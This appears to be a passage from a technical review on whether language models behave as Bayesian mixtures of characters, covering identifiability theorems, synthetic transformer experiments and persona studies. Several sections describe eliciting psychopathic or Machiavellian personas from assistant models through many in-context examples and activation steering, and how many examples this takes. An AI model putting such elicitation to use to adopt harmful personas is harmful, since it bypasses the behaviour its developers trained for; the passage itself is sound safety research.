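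De Finetti's theorem is the best-known result of this kind. Suppose the probabilities of an infinite sequence of As and Bs don't depend on order, so that AAB, ABA and BAA are equally likely, and likewise for longer texts. The sequence is then a mixture of independent coin tosses, in which a coin is chosen at random and tossed forever. Only one distribution of coins produces it, because the share of As in a long text approaches the chosen coin's probability of A, so we can recover the whole distribution from many long texts.

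Longer texts help much more than additional texts. With four-token texts, all four tokens match in 41.1% of texts from the two characters and 42.3% of texts from the continuum of speakers, so detecting the difference reliably would take several thousand texts. With 100 tokens, the two characters produce texts with roughly 80 or roughly 20 As and almost nothing in between, while the continuum produces between 40 and 60 As in nearly one text out of five. The three characters produce many texts with only one kind of token and many that are about half As. A few dozen texts of this length would be enough to tell which description was right.

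Even a unique mixture doesn't show that anything inside the system selects a component. Suppose we decide whether each sentence is rude or polite by drawing a ball from an urn. The urn starts with one rude ball and one polite ball, and after each draw we put the ball back along with another of the same kind. This gives every sequence the same probability as the earlier example, in which each text has its own rate of rudeness, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. By de Finetti's theorem, no other distribution of rates gives these probabilities, but the urn has no hidden rate. Its probabilities depend on what has already been drawn, just as a language model's depend on the text it has already produced.

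### Why text does not fit the theorems

Ordinary text doesn't satisfy the independence condition. A writer who has just written "New" is more likely to write "York" next, and one who has mentioned tomatoes is more likely to mention soil. If we require tokens to be independent within each component, differences between components must explain every such dependence, and we get components for gardening and for place names. One person who writes about both would then count as more than one character.

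We can reduce the problem by choosing observations that are less closely related. Someone's views on tax, taste in music and willingness to apologise might be nearly independent once we know what kind of person they are. But we would have to justify that independence. If views on tax and taste in music were still correlated within a character, that could mean either that we need another character or that the ones we have are more complicated than we thought.

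Some results allow limited dependence. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state can change from one step to the next, and each observation depends only on the current state. This would cover a speaker who switches from polite to rude partway through a text. Allman and colleagues show that 2r − 1 consecutive observations are generically enough to identify r states, even if each observation can take only two values. Their proof uses the state in the middle of the sequence. Given that state, the earlier observations, the middle one and the later ones are independent of each other, which provides the three groups that Kruskal's theorem needs.

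Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, go further and let each hidden value depend on the previous value as well as the current regime. They assume that the noise in each regime is Gaussian, that regimes tend to persist, and that for each regime, some histories make it clearly the most likely one. If the number of regimes is unknown, the switching probabilities must also satisfy a smoothness condition. These assumptions are reasonable for some physical systems, but it isn't clear what they would mean for a character in a novel.

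The flexibility of neural networks creates a different difficulty. If a component can be any distribution that a large network can represent, the family of possible components includes a warm writer, a stern writer and a writer who tosses a coin before each text to choose between warm and stern. The third is the average of the other two, so by Yakowitz and Spragins's condition the family is not identifiable.

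Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, encountered this problem while trying to separate the strategies a model uses to solve problems, such as different ways of sorting a list. They write that classical identifiability conditions "generally fail" for such an expressive generator. Every component can be a copy of the whole model, so that choosing between them makes no difference. The components can also differ sharply in ways unrelated to strategy. If we look for the split that carries the most information about an answer, we may get a division by length or formatting instead of one by strategy.

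They also show that a decomposition can be correct for each prompt even if its components mean different things on different prompts. Component 1 might be insertion sort on one list and merge sort on the next, with component 2 the other way round. For any list, the distribution of answers is the same as if the labels had stayed fixed.

The same ambiguity affects characters. Suppose that every text is about either politics or gardening, and that half the texts on each subject are rude. We can describe the texts as an equal mixture of a rude character and a polite one, or of one character who is rude only about politics and another who is rude only about gardening. Both descriptions fit the texts perfectly, but only the first has a component that behaves badly on both subjects, as the elicitation bounds require. We could tell which description is right only from texts that cover both subjects,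 so a test of whether a character is stable has to change the subject within a single text.

Looking inside the network would not necessarily solve this, since different steering directions can have similar effects on behaviour. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study the general problem of recovering hidden variables when the function that turns them into observations is also unknown. They conclude that the problem has no unique solution without further assumptions, which researchers can rarely check in practice. If the function is smooth and invertible, researchers can still separate the hidden variables that affect both of two groups of observations from those that affect only one. The paper's theory covers continuous data, so it doesn't apply directly to words, but it suggests a more modest aim than a complete list of characters. Researchers might be able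 to show that something influences a model's answers on both politics and gardening without being able to say exactly what it is.

### Mixtures and blends

Even if we can't determine the components, we can sometimes rule out a mixture in favour of a different kind of combination. Lee and colleagues propose a logarithmic pool, a blend that adds the characters' log-probabilities with fixed weights and then rescales. For the 0.8 and 0.2 characters with equal weights, A and B each get √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, which rescales to 0.5. The blend and the mixture are indistinguishable on a single token.

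For two-token texts, the blend gives each of the four possible texts the value √(0.64 × 0.04) or √(0.16 × 0.16), both of which are 0.16. After normalization, AA has a probability of 0.25 in the blend, compared with 0.34 in the mixture. Multiplying independent distributions produces another independent distribution, so in the blend the first token carries no information about the second. In the mixture, the first token is evidence about which character is writing. The probability that the next token is A rises to 0.68 after one A and almost 0.8 after ten, while in the blend it stays at 0.5 however many As came before.

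The difference between a mixture and a blend matters for elicitation. In the earlier example of two characters who make rude remarks with probabilities 0.9 and 0.001, a single rude remark doubles the mixture's rate of rudeness to 90%, but even a page of them doesn't change the blend's rate. A prompt that works by providing evidence about which character is speaking therefore has no effect on a blend.

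Correlation across a text is therefore an observable sign of a mixture, although correlation between neighbouring tokens is weak evidence. A single writer who repeats the previous token 68% of the time also produces AA with probability 0.34, and the correlation between neighbouring tokens is 0.36 in both cases. For tokens ten places apart, the correlation is still 0.36 in the mixture but only 0.36¹⁰, or about 0.00004, for the single writer. The evidence for a mixture comes from traits that still predict each other over long stretches of text, ideally after the subject has changed.

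Persistent correlation is evidence against a blend with fixed weights, but it doesn't show what the network does internally. Suppose the network blends the 0.8 and 0.2 characters by adding their weighted log-probabilities, and adjusts the weights as it reads. If it raises the first character's weight from 0.5 to about 0.77 after seeing one A, it will write another A with probability 0.68, as the mixture does. With a suitable adjustment after every token, the blend would assign each text the same probability as the mixture does.

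## Small models trained on known mixtures

If researchers generate the training text themselves, they know the mixture's components and prior weights. They can then calculate the correct posterior weights after every token and check whether a trained network computes something similar.

### What mixture data teaches a predictor

Suppose that the training texts come from a mixture. Training rewards a network for giving a high log-probability to the token that actually comes next. On average, no prediction scores better than the true probability of the next token given the text so far, which is

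P(next token | text) = Σₖ wₖ(text) · Pₖ(next token | text),

where Pₖ is component k and wₖ is its posterior weight. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, write the same factorisation with an integral, to allow for a continuum of components.

For example, suppose there are two equally common dice, one fair and one that rolls a six half the time. After a single six, the loaded die is three times as likely as the fair one, so the probability of another six is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1/6, or about 0.42. A network trained on enough sequences of rolls should predict 0.42 without being told there are two dice.

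In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) use the term "Bayes-filtered" for transformers trained on data of this kind. They credit Xie and colleagues with proposing in 2021 that the same process explains in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. On that account, the examples are evidence about which of many latent tasks produced the text.

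The argument is about an ideal predictor with unlimited data and capacity. A network could also predict correctly without representing either die, as in the urn example.

### Dice, regression and Markov chains

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on three kinds of mixture and looked for the mixture components inside them. In the first, each component is a loaded six-sided die, and a text is 128 rolls of one die. In the second, each component is a set of six regression weights, and a text alternates between random inputs and their weighted sums plus noise. In the third, each component is a Markov chain, a table of the probability of each of six symbols given the one before it, and a text is 192 symbols long. The networks for dice and Markov chains have six layers and activations of 128 numbers,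 and each took less than 15 minutes to train on one graphics card.

Yan and colleagues first used three components per mixture. For each component, they computed a task vector θₖ, the average activation late in texts from that component minus the average over all three. They then tested four properties, P0 to P3, each stronger than the one before.

P0 holds if, late in a text, the activation depends only on the component and the latest token. P1 adds that these two influences simply sum, so that the component shifts the activation by the same amount whatever the latest token is. P2 concerns the earlier part of the text, when the component is still uncertain. It requires the activation h to be approximately

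h ≈ μ + Σₖ βₖθₖ + ν,

where μ is the average activation at that position, ν depends only on the latest token, and the coefficients βₖ are non-negative and sum to one. With three components, the middle term is a point in a triangle with a task vector at each corner. P3 says that the coefficients βₖ are the posterior weights wₖ. As evidence accumulates, the point should therefore move from the middle of the triangle to the corner for the correct component, at the speed that Bayes' rule dictates.

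P0 held well. At the end of a text, the component and the latest token together explained more than 99% of the variation in the last layer for dice and Markov chains, and more than 91% in every reported layer for all three mixtures. P1 and P2 held in the middle layers but not always in the last ones. In the last layer of the Markov network, about half of the explained variation came from interactions between component and token, and the formula above accounted for only 52% of the variation. Yan and colleagues attributed this to the network preparing its output, because its next-token scores accounted for almost all of the interaction when they were added to the analysis.

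P3 is the important test because it compares the inside of the network with a calculation that doesn't involve the network. In a middle layer of the Markov network, the coefficients predicted 98% of the variation in the exact posterior. The component with the largest coefficient also had the largest posterior weight at essentially every position tested. When Yan and colleagues replaced the task vectors with random vectors of the same length, the coefficients predicted only 16% of the variation, and the top component matched at 72% of positions.

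The task vectors come from texts labelled by component, but they can also be found without such labels, which nobody has for natural text. Once the effect of the latest token was removed, a standard clustering method recovered the same three vectors from unlabelled activations, and every cluster contained texts from only one component. Someone still has to specify the number of clusters, and the result also depended on the researchers knowing what to remove. In a network trained on 64 additional rare components, clustering without removing the latest token's effect produced coefficients that identified the right component only 51% of the time.

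### Changing the weights by hand

Yan and colleagues tested whether the network uses the coefficients by replacing them with random ones while the network ran, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the network uses them as posterior weights, it should predict the next token as though the new weights were correct, regardless of the text it has read.

The network's output mostly shifted to match the prediction implied by the new weights. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

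Two controls support this result. The first kept the same plane of activation space but assigned its corners to the wrong components. Swapping two corners of the Markov triangle gave a divergence of 0.14, and misassigning all three gave 0.20, hardly better than no intervention. The result therefore depends on the individual task vectors as well as the plane they span. The second control tested whether the network uses only the most likely component. Steering to that component alone gave a divergence of 0.09, worse than the 0.06 from steering to the full set of weights. The difference was largest near the middle of the triangle, where using one component discards the most information.

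These networks are like the clerk with two former managers, except that here the weighting reproduces the mixture exactly, or nearly so. Adding the components' scores before softmax would give a logarithmic pool instead, so the network needs an extra step. Yan and colleagues prove that two additional transformer blocks would be enough. The first looks up what each component predicts after the latest token and averages those predictions, weighted by the coefficients. The second takes the logarithm of the average, and softmax then reverses the logarithm. The proof shows that a transformer can compute a mixture from task vectors this way, but not that training finds this method.

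### Too many components to store

After training networks on only three components, Yan and colleagues added between one and 1,024 rare ones. The three common components supplied 90% of the training texts, and the rare ones shared the other 10%. They compared each network with two ideal predictors. One applies Bayes' rule to the components used in training, and the other applies it to every component that could have been used. For dice, the second predictor gives a probability of (n + 1)/(t + 6) that the next roll is a six, where n is the number of sixes in the first t rolls.

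The networks behaved like the first predictor when there were few rare components and like the second when there were many. The second predictor also works on dice that never appeared in training. For Markov chains, the change came at about 150 rare components. It came at about 32 components in a narrower network with activations of 32 numbers, and at about 390 in one with activations of 512 numbers.

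Whether the network used its list depended on the amount of data for each rare component rather than on the number of components. The rare components shared a fixed 10% of the data, so adding more of them left less for each. When Yan and colleagues held the amount per component constant, the network kept using its list with as many as 256 rare components, the most that this design allowed. When the components were more complicated, the network stopped using its list at a smaller number of them. In a variant with eight symbols, the change came at about 360 rare components when each symbol depended on the previous one, at about 70 when it depended on the previous two, and at about 10 when it depended on the previous three.

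Raventós and colleagues first reported this kind of task-diversity threshold in 2023, for regression. Aswadi and colleagues point out that the network above the threshold is not the ideal predictor for its own training data, because the ideal predictor would still use the list. The argument from ideal prediction is therefore not enough to predict which mixture a real network will learn.

The threshold appears in many settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found it consistently across experimental conditions, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that it persists when the training tasks have a shared structure. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured diversity in a way that doesn't depend on the number of tasks and still found a transition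 from a specialised solution to a general one.

The length of training also matters. At intermediate diversity, a network often learns the general solution first and the list later. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that the time needed to memorise the list grows without limit as the number of tasks approaches roughly 7,000, and conjectures that the network would never memorise a longer list. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives that, in a simple model of documents about different topics, the specialised solution's excess loss after M training tokens is about P/(2M), where P is the number of parameters needed to describe all the topics. This fits the finding that data per component matters more than the number of components.

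### Two mechanisms in one network

A network that handles unfamiliar dice can't keep all the relevant information in the triangle. Three task vectors span only a plane, but the possible predictions for a six-sided die vary in five independent ways. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that if the predictions vary in many more dimensions than the task vectors span, an accurate network whose output changes smoothly with its activations must also use other directions.

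In networks trained on many rare components, the other directions were nearly orthogonal to the plane of the task vectors. This alone is weak evidence, since two random planes in 128 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. But early in training, the direction that mattered most for predicting unfamiliar Markov chains overlapped with the plane five to nine times as much as a random direction would. The overlap fell to chance as the general solution developed, so training must have produced the separation.

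Yan and colleagues tested whether the two sets of directions have different functions by suppressing each set in turn and measuring how much of the benefit of context the network lost. A loss of 100% means that the network predicted no better than it would without the preceding text. They found the orthogonal directions by searching for those whose suppression did the most damage on rare components, using no texts from the common components.

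| Mixture | Directions suppressed | Benefit lost on common components | Benefit lost on unfamiliar components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Orthogonal | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Orthogonal | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Orthogonal | 3% | 85% |

This pattern is a double dissociation, meaning that damage to either mechanism leaves the other largely intact. Some losses exceed 100% because the intervention subtracts more than the whole component of the activation along those directions, which can make the network perform worse than if it had read nothing. Suppressing random orthogonal directions caused losses of only 2% to 3%. Yan and colleagues had chosen which middle layers to average over partly based on the interventions' effects, so they repeated the dice and Markov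 experiments with new random seeds and the layers fixed in advance. The dissociation appeared every time, with losses of 177% and 130% on common components. It disappears in the last layers, where both mechanisms feed into the same prediction.

The orthogonal directions seem to carry running statistics. In the later layers of the dice network, the frequency of each face so far accounted for most of the variation along them, and in the Markov network the frequency of each pair of symbols did. Running statistics are enough to compute the formula (n + 1)/(t + 6), which is the six-sided version of the urn from the discussion of de Finetti's theorem. That urn produces an exact mixture over a continuum of components without containing any of them. The output of such a network can therefore be a statistical mixture even if only the mixture's common components exist as separate objects inside the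 network.

After 60 sixes in a row, the formula gives a probability of 61/66, or 92%, for another six, even if no die in the training data was nearly that biased. A prompt can therefore push a network that follows the formula towards behaviour that none of its training components showed. Even if every badly behaved source were removed from the training data, some prompt might still elicit bad behaviour.

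### Nested brackets

All of these results depend on the fact that, once we know which die or Markov chain produced a text, at most the latest token helps to predict the next one. Yan and colleagues extended the analysis to chains in which each token depends on up to ten previous ones, and most of the results still held as long as the analysis took that many recent tokens into account.

They then tried a mixture with no such limit. Each component was a string of 20 correctly nested brackets, scattered in order among random digits. To predict the next bracket, a network may need information about a bracket that opened much earlier. Even P0 failed on this mixture. At positions that required matching a distant bracket, the component and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in the activations.

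The complete sequence of brackets so far left only about 3% of the variation unexplained, while the number of brackets still open left between 58% and 84% unexplained, depending on the layer. A classifier could also tell apart all 35 possible sequences of seven brackets from the activations with 98.6% accuracy. The network had kept the whole history instead of compressing it into a position among a few task vectors. A method that looks for one stable vector per component would find nothing meaningful here, even though the training data was a mixture of known components.

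### Tracking a state that changes

A speaker's mood or purpose can change during a text, unlike a die, which stays the same throughout. The unobserved state in a hidden Markov model can change in the same way. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on text from hidden Markov models and asked whether the activations contain the belief state, meaning the posterior probabilities of the hidden states given the text so far.

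One example is a process that repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit. At the start, an observer who doesn't know the current step expects 0 and 1 with equal probability. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer again expects 0 and 1 equally, but now knows that the next token will reveal the step. The observer's belief states differ at these two points even though the next-token predictions are the same.

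Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the triangle reproduced this fractal. The map also worked on the 80% of the data they had not used to fit it, and the fractal disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the texts.

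Another process outputs two random bits and then a third bit that indicates whether they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. Distances between activations closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) but only weakly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). The activations therefore contained information that was useful only for later predictions. No single layer contained the whole pattern, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all layers to recover it.

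According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), recurrent networks contain the same geometry, and attention in a transformer can be understood as building it by moving information around the space of beliefs. Trained networks tend to represent belief states linearly, but this isn't logically necessary, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit process perfectly without a linear representation.

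Shai and colleagues suggest that different users represented in the training text are like separate hidden Markov models with no transitions between them. A model would then have to infer both who is writing and what state that person is in. Each writer would be a stable character in the sense defined earlier, but each process in their experiments was a single connected system, so they tested only whether models track states. They showed that the belief states are present in the activations, but did not test whether the network computes them by Bayesian updating.

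### Reading the prior from unprompted samples

Researchers can also recover a network's components from its outputs alone. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They let the network generate long sequences with no prompt. The share of ones in each sequence estimates the bias of the coin the network was, in effect, tossing, so a histogram of these shares estimates the network's prior over coins. The histogram closely matched the true prior. When they started the sequences with 27 zeros and 5 ones, the histogram matched the correct posterior.

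Baker and colleagues tested the method on two more networks, one trained on coins and one on two-symbol Markov chains, using 5,000 unprompted sequences of 2,000 tokens each. The recovered priors again followed the exact ones. Aswadi and colleagues also observed the task-diversity threshold with this method. With eight training components, the samples clustered around them, and with more components the posterior moved towards the one based on every possible component.

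The method recovers a whole distribution, so it could distinguish a single blended character from a mixture of characters with the same average.

The method works only if the network's output has the right structure. For coins, the order of tokens must not affect a sequence's probability, at least in the long run. Aswadi and colleagues could not verify this for trained transformers. When they gave the regression network a prompt unlike its training data, the samples matched neither ideal posterior, and they could not tell whether the network or the method caused the mismatch. The method also requires a statistic that identifies the component, such as the share of ones. For a character, we would have to decide what to measure. Finally, 5,000 samples would almost certainly miss a component that accounts for one text in 26 billion, like the one in the worked example for the elicitation bound.

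### From known mixtures to natural text

These experiments show that training on next-token prediction alone can produce a network with separable components, weights on those components that follow Bayes' rule, and outputs that change as they should when someone changes the weights. Transformers are therefore capable of learning this structure, but whether language models contain characters is still open to doubt. It is harder to tell whether natural text resembles the mixtures used in these experiments.

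Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their components were simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating into French, and the prompts contained worked examples. They fitted coefficients on five task vectors and checked whether the largest one matched the task in the prompt. After one example, it matched about as often as chance, and after four, it matched at least 97% of the time in every model. In every model except Gemma-3-4B, prompts for strange variants of the tasks, such as repeating a word twice, stayed nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. They saw a similar movement towards one corner when they used personas instead of tasks.

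The results for pretrained models are weaker evidence than the synthetic results. Yan and colleagues chose the tasks and built each task vector from prompts with 20 examples, so other 20-example prompts for the same task were likely to land near it. The synthetic result was impressive because the coefficients had the correct values on the way to the corner, but nobody can calculate the correct values for natural text. Yan and colleagues therefore present the results for pretrained models as an analogy, not as a test of P3, and they did not intervene on those models' activations.

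There are also reasons to expect models trained on natural text to behave differently. Shai and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor needs at least as many activation dimensions as the process behind the text has hidden states. Natural language has far too many states for that, so a language model can hold only a compressed version of its belief state, and we don't know what the compression discards. Natural text also has the kind of long-range dependence on which task vectors failed in the bracket experiment. A character's next line in a novel may depend on a promise made 200 pages earlier. Baker and colleagues write that real-world transformers fit the latent-posterior factorisation "at best loosely".

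The threshold experiments suggest that a language model may store some common types of character as separate components and piece together everyone else from running evidence about style, opinions and mood. If so, a list of its characters would be accurate for those common types and arbitrary for the rest. If a component were only a set of frequencies for 50,000 words, then by the formula for topics, reducing the excess loss to 0.01 per token would take 50 tokens per parameter. That is 2.5 million tokens per component, or about 20 novels. Very few individual authors have written that much, but there is far more text from broad types such as the helpful expert or the angry commenter. Real characters also share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so each would need fewer parameters of its own.

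## How personas respond to evidence in the prompt

If a large model holds a mixture of characters, we can predict how their weights should respond to a prompt, even though nobody can calculate the correct posterior weights for natural text. Suppose the prompt lists statements that one character would make, and that the statements are independent given who is speaking. By Bayes' rule, each statement adds its log-likelihood ratio to the character's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its posterior weight to the weight of everything else. The log-odds should therefore rise roughly linearly with the number of statements, while the weight follows an S-shaped curve. If the log-odds start at −6 and each statement adds 1, the weight is about 0.25% with no statements, 12% after four, 50% after six and 88% after eight.

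### Questionnaires answered in character

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) looked for this curve in assistant models, using five persona datasets of 1,000 items each. The datasets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each item quotes a statement and asks whether it is something "you would say". The persona would answer "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the rest, so a model can't match the persona by repeating one word. Each prompt contained up to 128 items with the persona's answers, followed by a new item from the same dataset. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to the persona's answer to the new item.

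They also steered the model at one layer, with a strength m. The direction was the difference between the model's average activations on answers that fit the persona and on answers that didn't. They then fitted an equation with two hypotheses, the persona and everything else:

log-odds of the persona = b + am + γN^(1−η).

Here b is the prior log-odds and N is the number of examples. The constants a and γ convert steering and examples, respectively, into evidence, and η controls how quickly the evidence added by each further example shrinks. Bigelow and colleagues use α for η, but α is already the prior weight here, and η matches the exponent in Wolf and colleagues' weaker version of distinguishability.

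The equation's predictions had an average correlation with held-out probabilities of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The equation also predicted how many examples it took for the persona's answer to become more likely than not, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. It fit the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct equally well, but that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

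These correlations are less impressive than they sound. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four parameters separately for each model and persona, using averages over 100 random prompts at each of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. They held out about three neighbouring strengths at a time, so they were mostly testing interpolation on a smooth surface whose shape the remaining data had already determined. They did not hold out a persona or the longest prompts.

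### Why steering looks like a change of prior

If a persona's log-odds are a linear function of the activations, adding m times a direction changes them by the same amount for every prompt. The prior log-odds in Bayes' rule are also a constant, to which the prompt adds its evidence. The equation therefore treats steering as a change of prior, and steering and examples can substitute for each other.

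For example, let b = −6, γ = 1 and η = ½. Without steering, the persona reaches even odds after 36 examples, because √36 = 6. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. Bigelow and colleagues found such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at steering strengths between −3 and 3 for the first three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones.

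At greater steering strengths, steering no longer acts like a change in the prior. The probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even in prompts with many examples, whereas continually raising a prior should move it towards 100%. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

Even where steering works, a one-word answer can't show that it has changed a prior. A model with a single character would also give the persona's answer more often if steering made that character more callous. As with the sycophancy score, we would need longer replies to see whether some had become thoroughly callous or all had become slightly more callous.

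### Evidence that counts for less and less

With two fixed characters and independent answers, the evidence should grow in proportion to N, the number of examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues start from such a rule, in which every answer that contradicts a hypothesis lowers its log-likelihood by the same amount. They then multiply the total by N^(−η), so with η = ½, a hundred examples count as ten. They chose this form because earlier research on long prompts had found power laws. The discount is a correction to make the equation fit and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

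Wolf and colleagues' main bound assumes that each sentence contributes at least a constant amount of evidence, β, so the prompt length grows in proportion to the evidence required. If the evidence per sentence instead falls as 1/√n over a prompt of n sentences (η = ½), the length grows roughly with the square of the evidence required. In the worked example with β = 1, making the unwanted persona another thousand times rarer adds 7 sentences at the constant rate, but about 115 at the falling rate. If evidence does fall this way, making a persona rarer would give more protection than the constant-rate bound suggests, although a prompt could still elicit it.

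The fitted prior log-odds also differ from the logarithm of α, the weight of a component over a whole text. The probability of an unbroken run limits α, as it did for the model that was rude at random. With b = −6, γ = 1 and η = ½, the model gives the persona's answer to the first question about one time in 400, but the probability that it gives the persona's answer 128 times in a row is about e⁻⁹⁵. A component that always gives the persona's answer can therefore have an α of at most about e⁻⁹⁵.

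A mixture of two fixed characters would normally change its answers much faster. Suppose one character always gives the persona's answer and the other gives it 5% of the time. Each example then adds about 3 to the log-odds of the persona, so a persona with a prior weight of one in a million is ahead after five examples. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, which needed only a few examples, fits this pattern better than the smaller models do.

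A mixture with more components could explain the slower change. In the earlier example, each text has its own rate of rudeness anywhere between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of another rude sentence after n rude ones are log(n + 1), which grows even more slowly than √n. A continuum of more and less callous characters could have a similar effect. Averaging could also contribute. If some prompts change the model's answers after 10 examples and others after 60, the average rises more gradually than the curve for either group. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation fits averages better than individual cases.

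The shape of the curve is not enough to choose between these explanations. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted an exact-mixture formula with constant evidence per example to small transformers trained on text from five hidden Markov models. It fitted about as well as three alternatives, including a power law, and all four had typical errors of 2.7% to 2.8% of the average probability. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the exact-mixture formula did best, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the power law. But the training text here really was a mixture of fixed components.

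Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. They concluded that post-training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but did not make the behaviour harder to learn from examples. This agrees with one part of Wolf and colleagues' conjecture, that post-training lowers α.

### Persona coefficients in the activations

Yan and colleagues looked for persona weights inside the network, using statements from the same collection of personas. Each prompt listed first-person statements by one persona and ended with "Another statement about myself:". They chose psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness, the three most distinct of the five personas they had measured. For each, they built a vector from the activations at the end of 128-statement lists. They then described the activations at the end of other lists as a combination of the three vectors,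 with coefficients that summed to one.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the coefficient on the prompted persona rose from 1/3 to about 0.95. For some lists, the three vectors accounted for about 85% of the activation's squared distance from the average (an R² of 0.85).

| Number of statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
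| R² | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The method largely determines both ends of this curve. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so the calculation gives 1/3 for any model. With 128 statements, the prompt is the same kind as those used to produce the vectors. There is no true posterior to compare the curve with between these ends.

The intermediate values would be strange as posterior weights, because a reader who had to choose among these three personas would probably be more than 73% sure long before the 64th statement. The largest increase, from 0.73 to 0.95, comes with the last doubling of the list, when R² also more than doubles. The coefficient may therefore partly measure how closely a prompt resembles the long lists used to derive the vectors.

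An experiment with mixed lists is a better test. Yan and colleagues mixed statements of psychopathy and of interest in science in lists of 32, and found that the psychopathy coefficient rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathic statements (a correlation of 0.985). They compare this to the intermediate weights in their synthetic networks. But a posterior over two fixed personas should respond much more sharply. If each statement gives one unit of evidence for its own persona, then 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones leave 16 units for psychopathy, and its posterior weight is almost exactly 1. Even if we divide the evidence by √32, as the discount with η = ½ would, the weight is 94%. For this mix, the coefficient moved only about three-quarters of the way between its two extremes, as an average over the statements would.

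The coefficients were clearest at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These early layers also suggest that the model is averaging the statements in the list, because a single attention layer is enough to pool them, as Yan and colleagues point out. I think the coefficient probably reflects the average content of the list more than the probability that a particular person wrote it.

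Yan and colleagues repeated the measurement with the yes/no format and five personas. In Llama, the coefficient correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the persona's answers, so it is related to what the model does. However, the coefficient levelled off at about 0.7. They suggest that a "No" to another persona's statement is weak evidence, because every persona except the one the statement belongs to would also say "No". They estimate that a "Yes" provides about 2.3 bits and a "No" only 0.3. This could explain why the coefficient rises slowly, but a posterior should still approach 1 as examples accumulate.

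### Surprise at another character's words

Another way to look for updating is to measure surprise, the negative log-probability of each token, as a model reads text in an unexpected voice. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answer a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The model then processed each reply twice, once with the original role prompt and once with a prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, the average surprise was two to three times as high with the assistant prompt, but the gap had narrowed by the 80th token.

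G. suggests that the model's posterior moves away from the Assistant and towards the role as it reads. If the model is an exact mixture and the pirate has weight w under the assistant prompt, the total extra surprise at the pirate's text can't exceed log 1/w, the same limit used earlier to check Wolf and colleagues' stand-ins. For a weight of one in a billion, the limit is 20.7 nats, or about 1.04 per token over 20 tokens and 0.26 per token over 80. A narrowing per-token gap is weaker evidence on its own, because a model that picks up vocabulary and style from recent text would also become less surprised.

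G.'s main experiment tested whether the model could recognise its own text when it played different personas. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, from librarian to dragon. It then judged, under each persona and as the plain Assistant, whether it had written each summary. Each persona was more likely than any other to claim its own summaries, and did so with an average probability of 0.78. The personas are therefore separable to some extent, even in a single sentence. But the judgements were asymmetrical, since the pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30.

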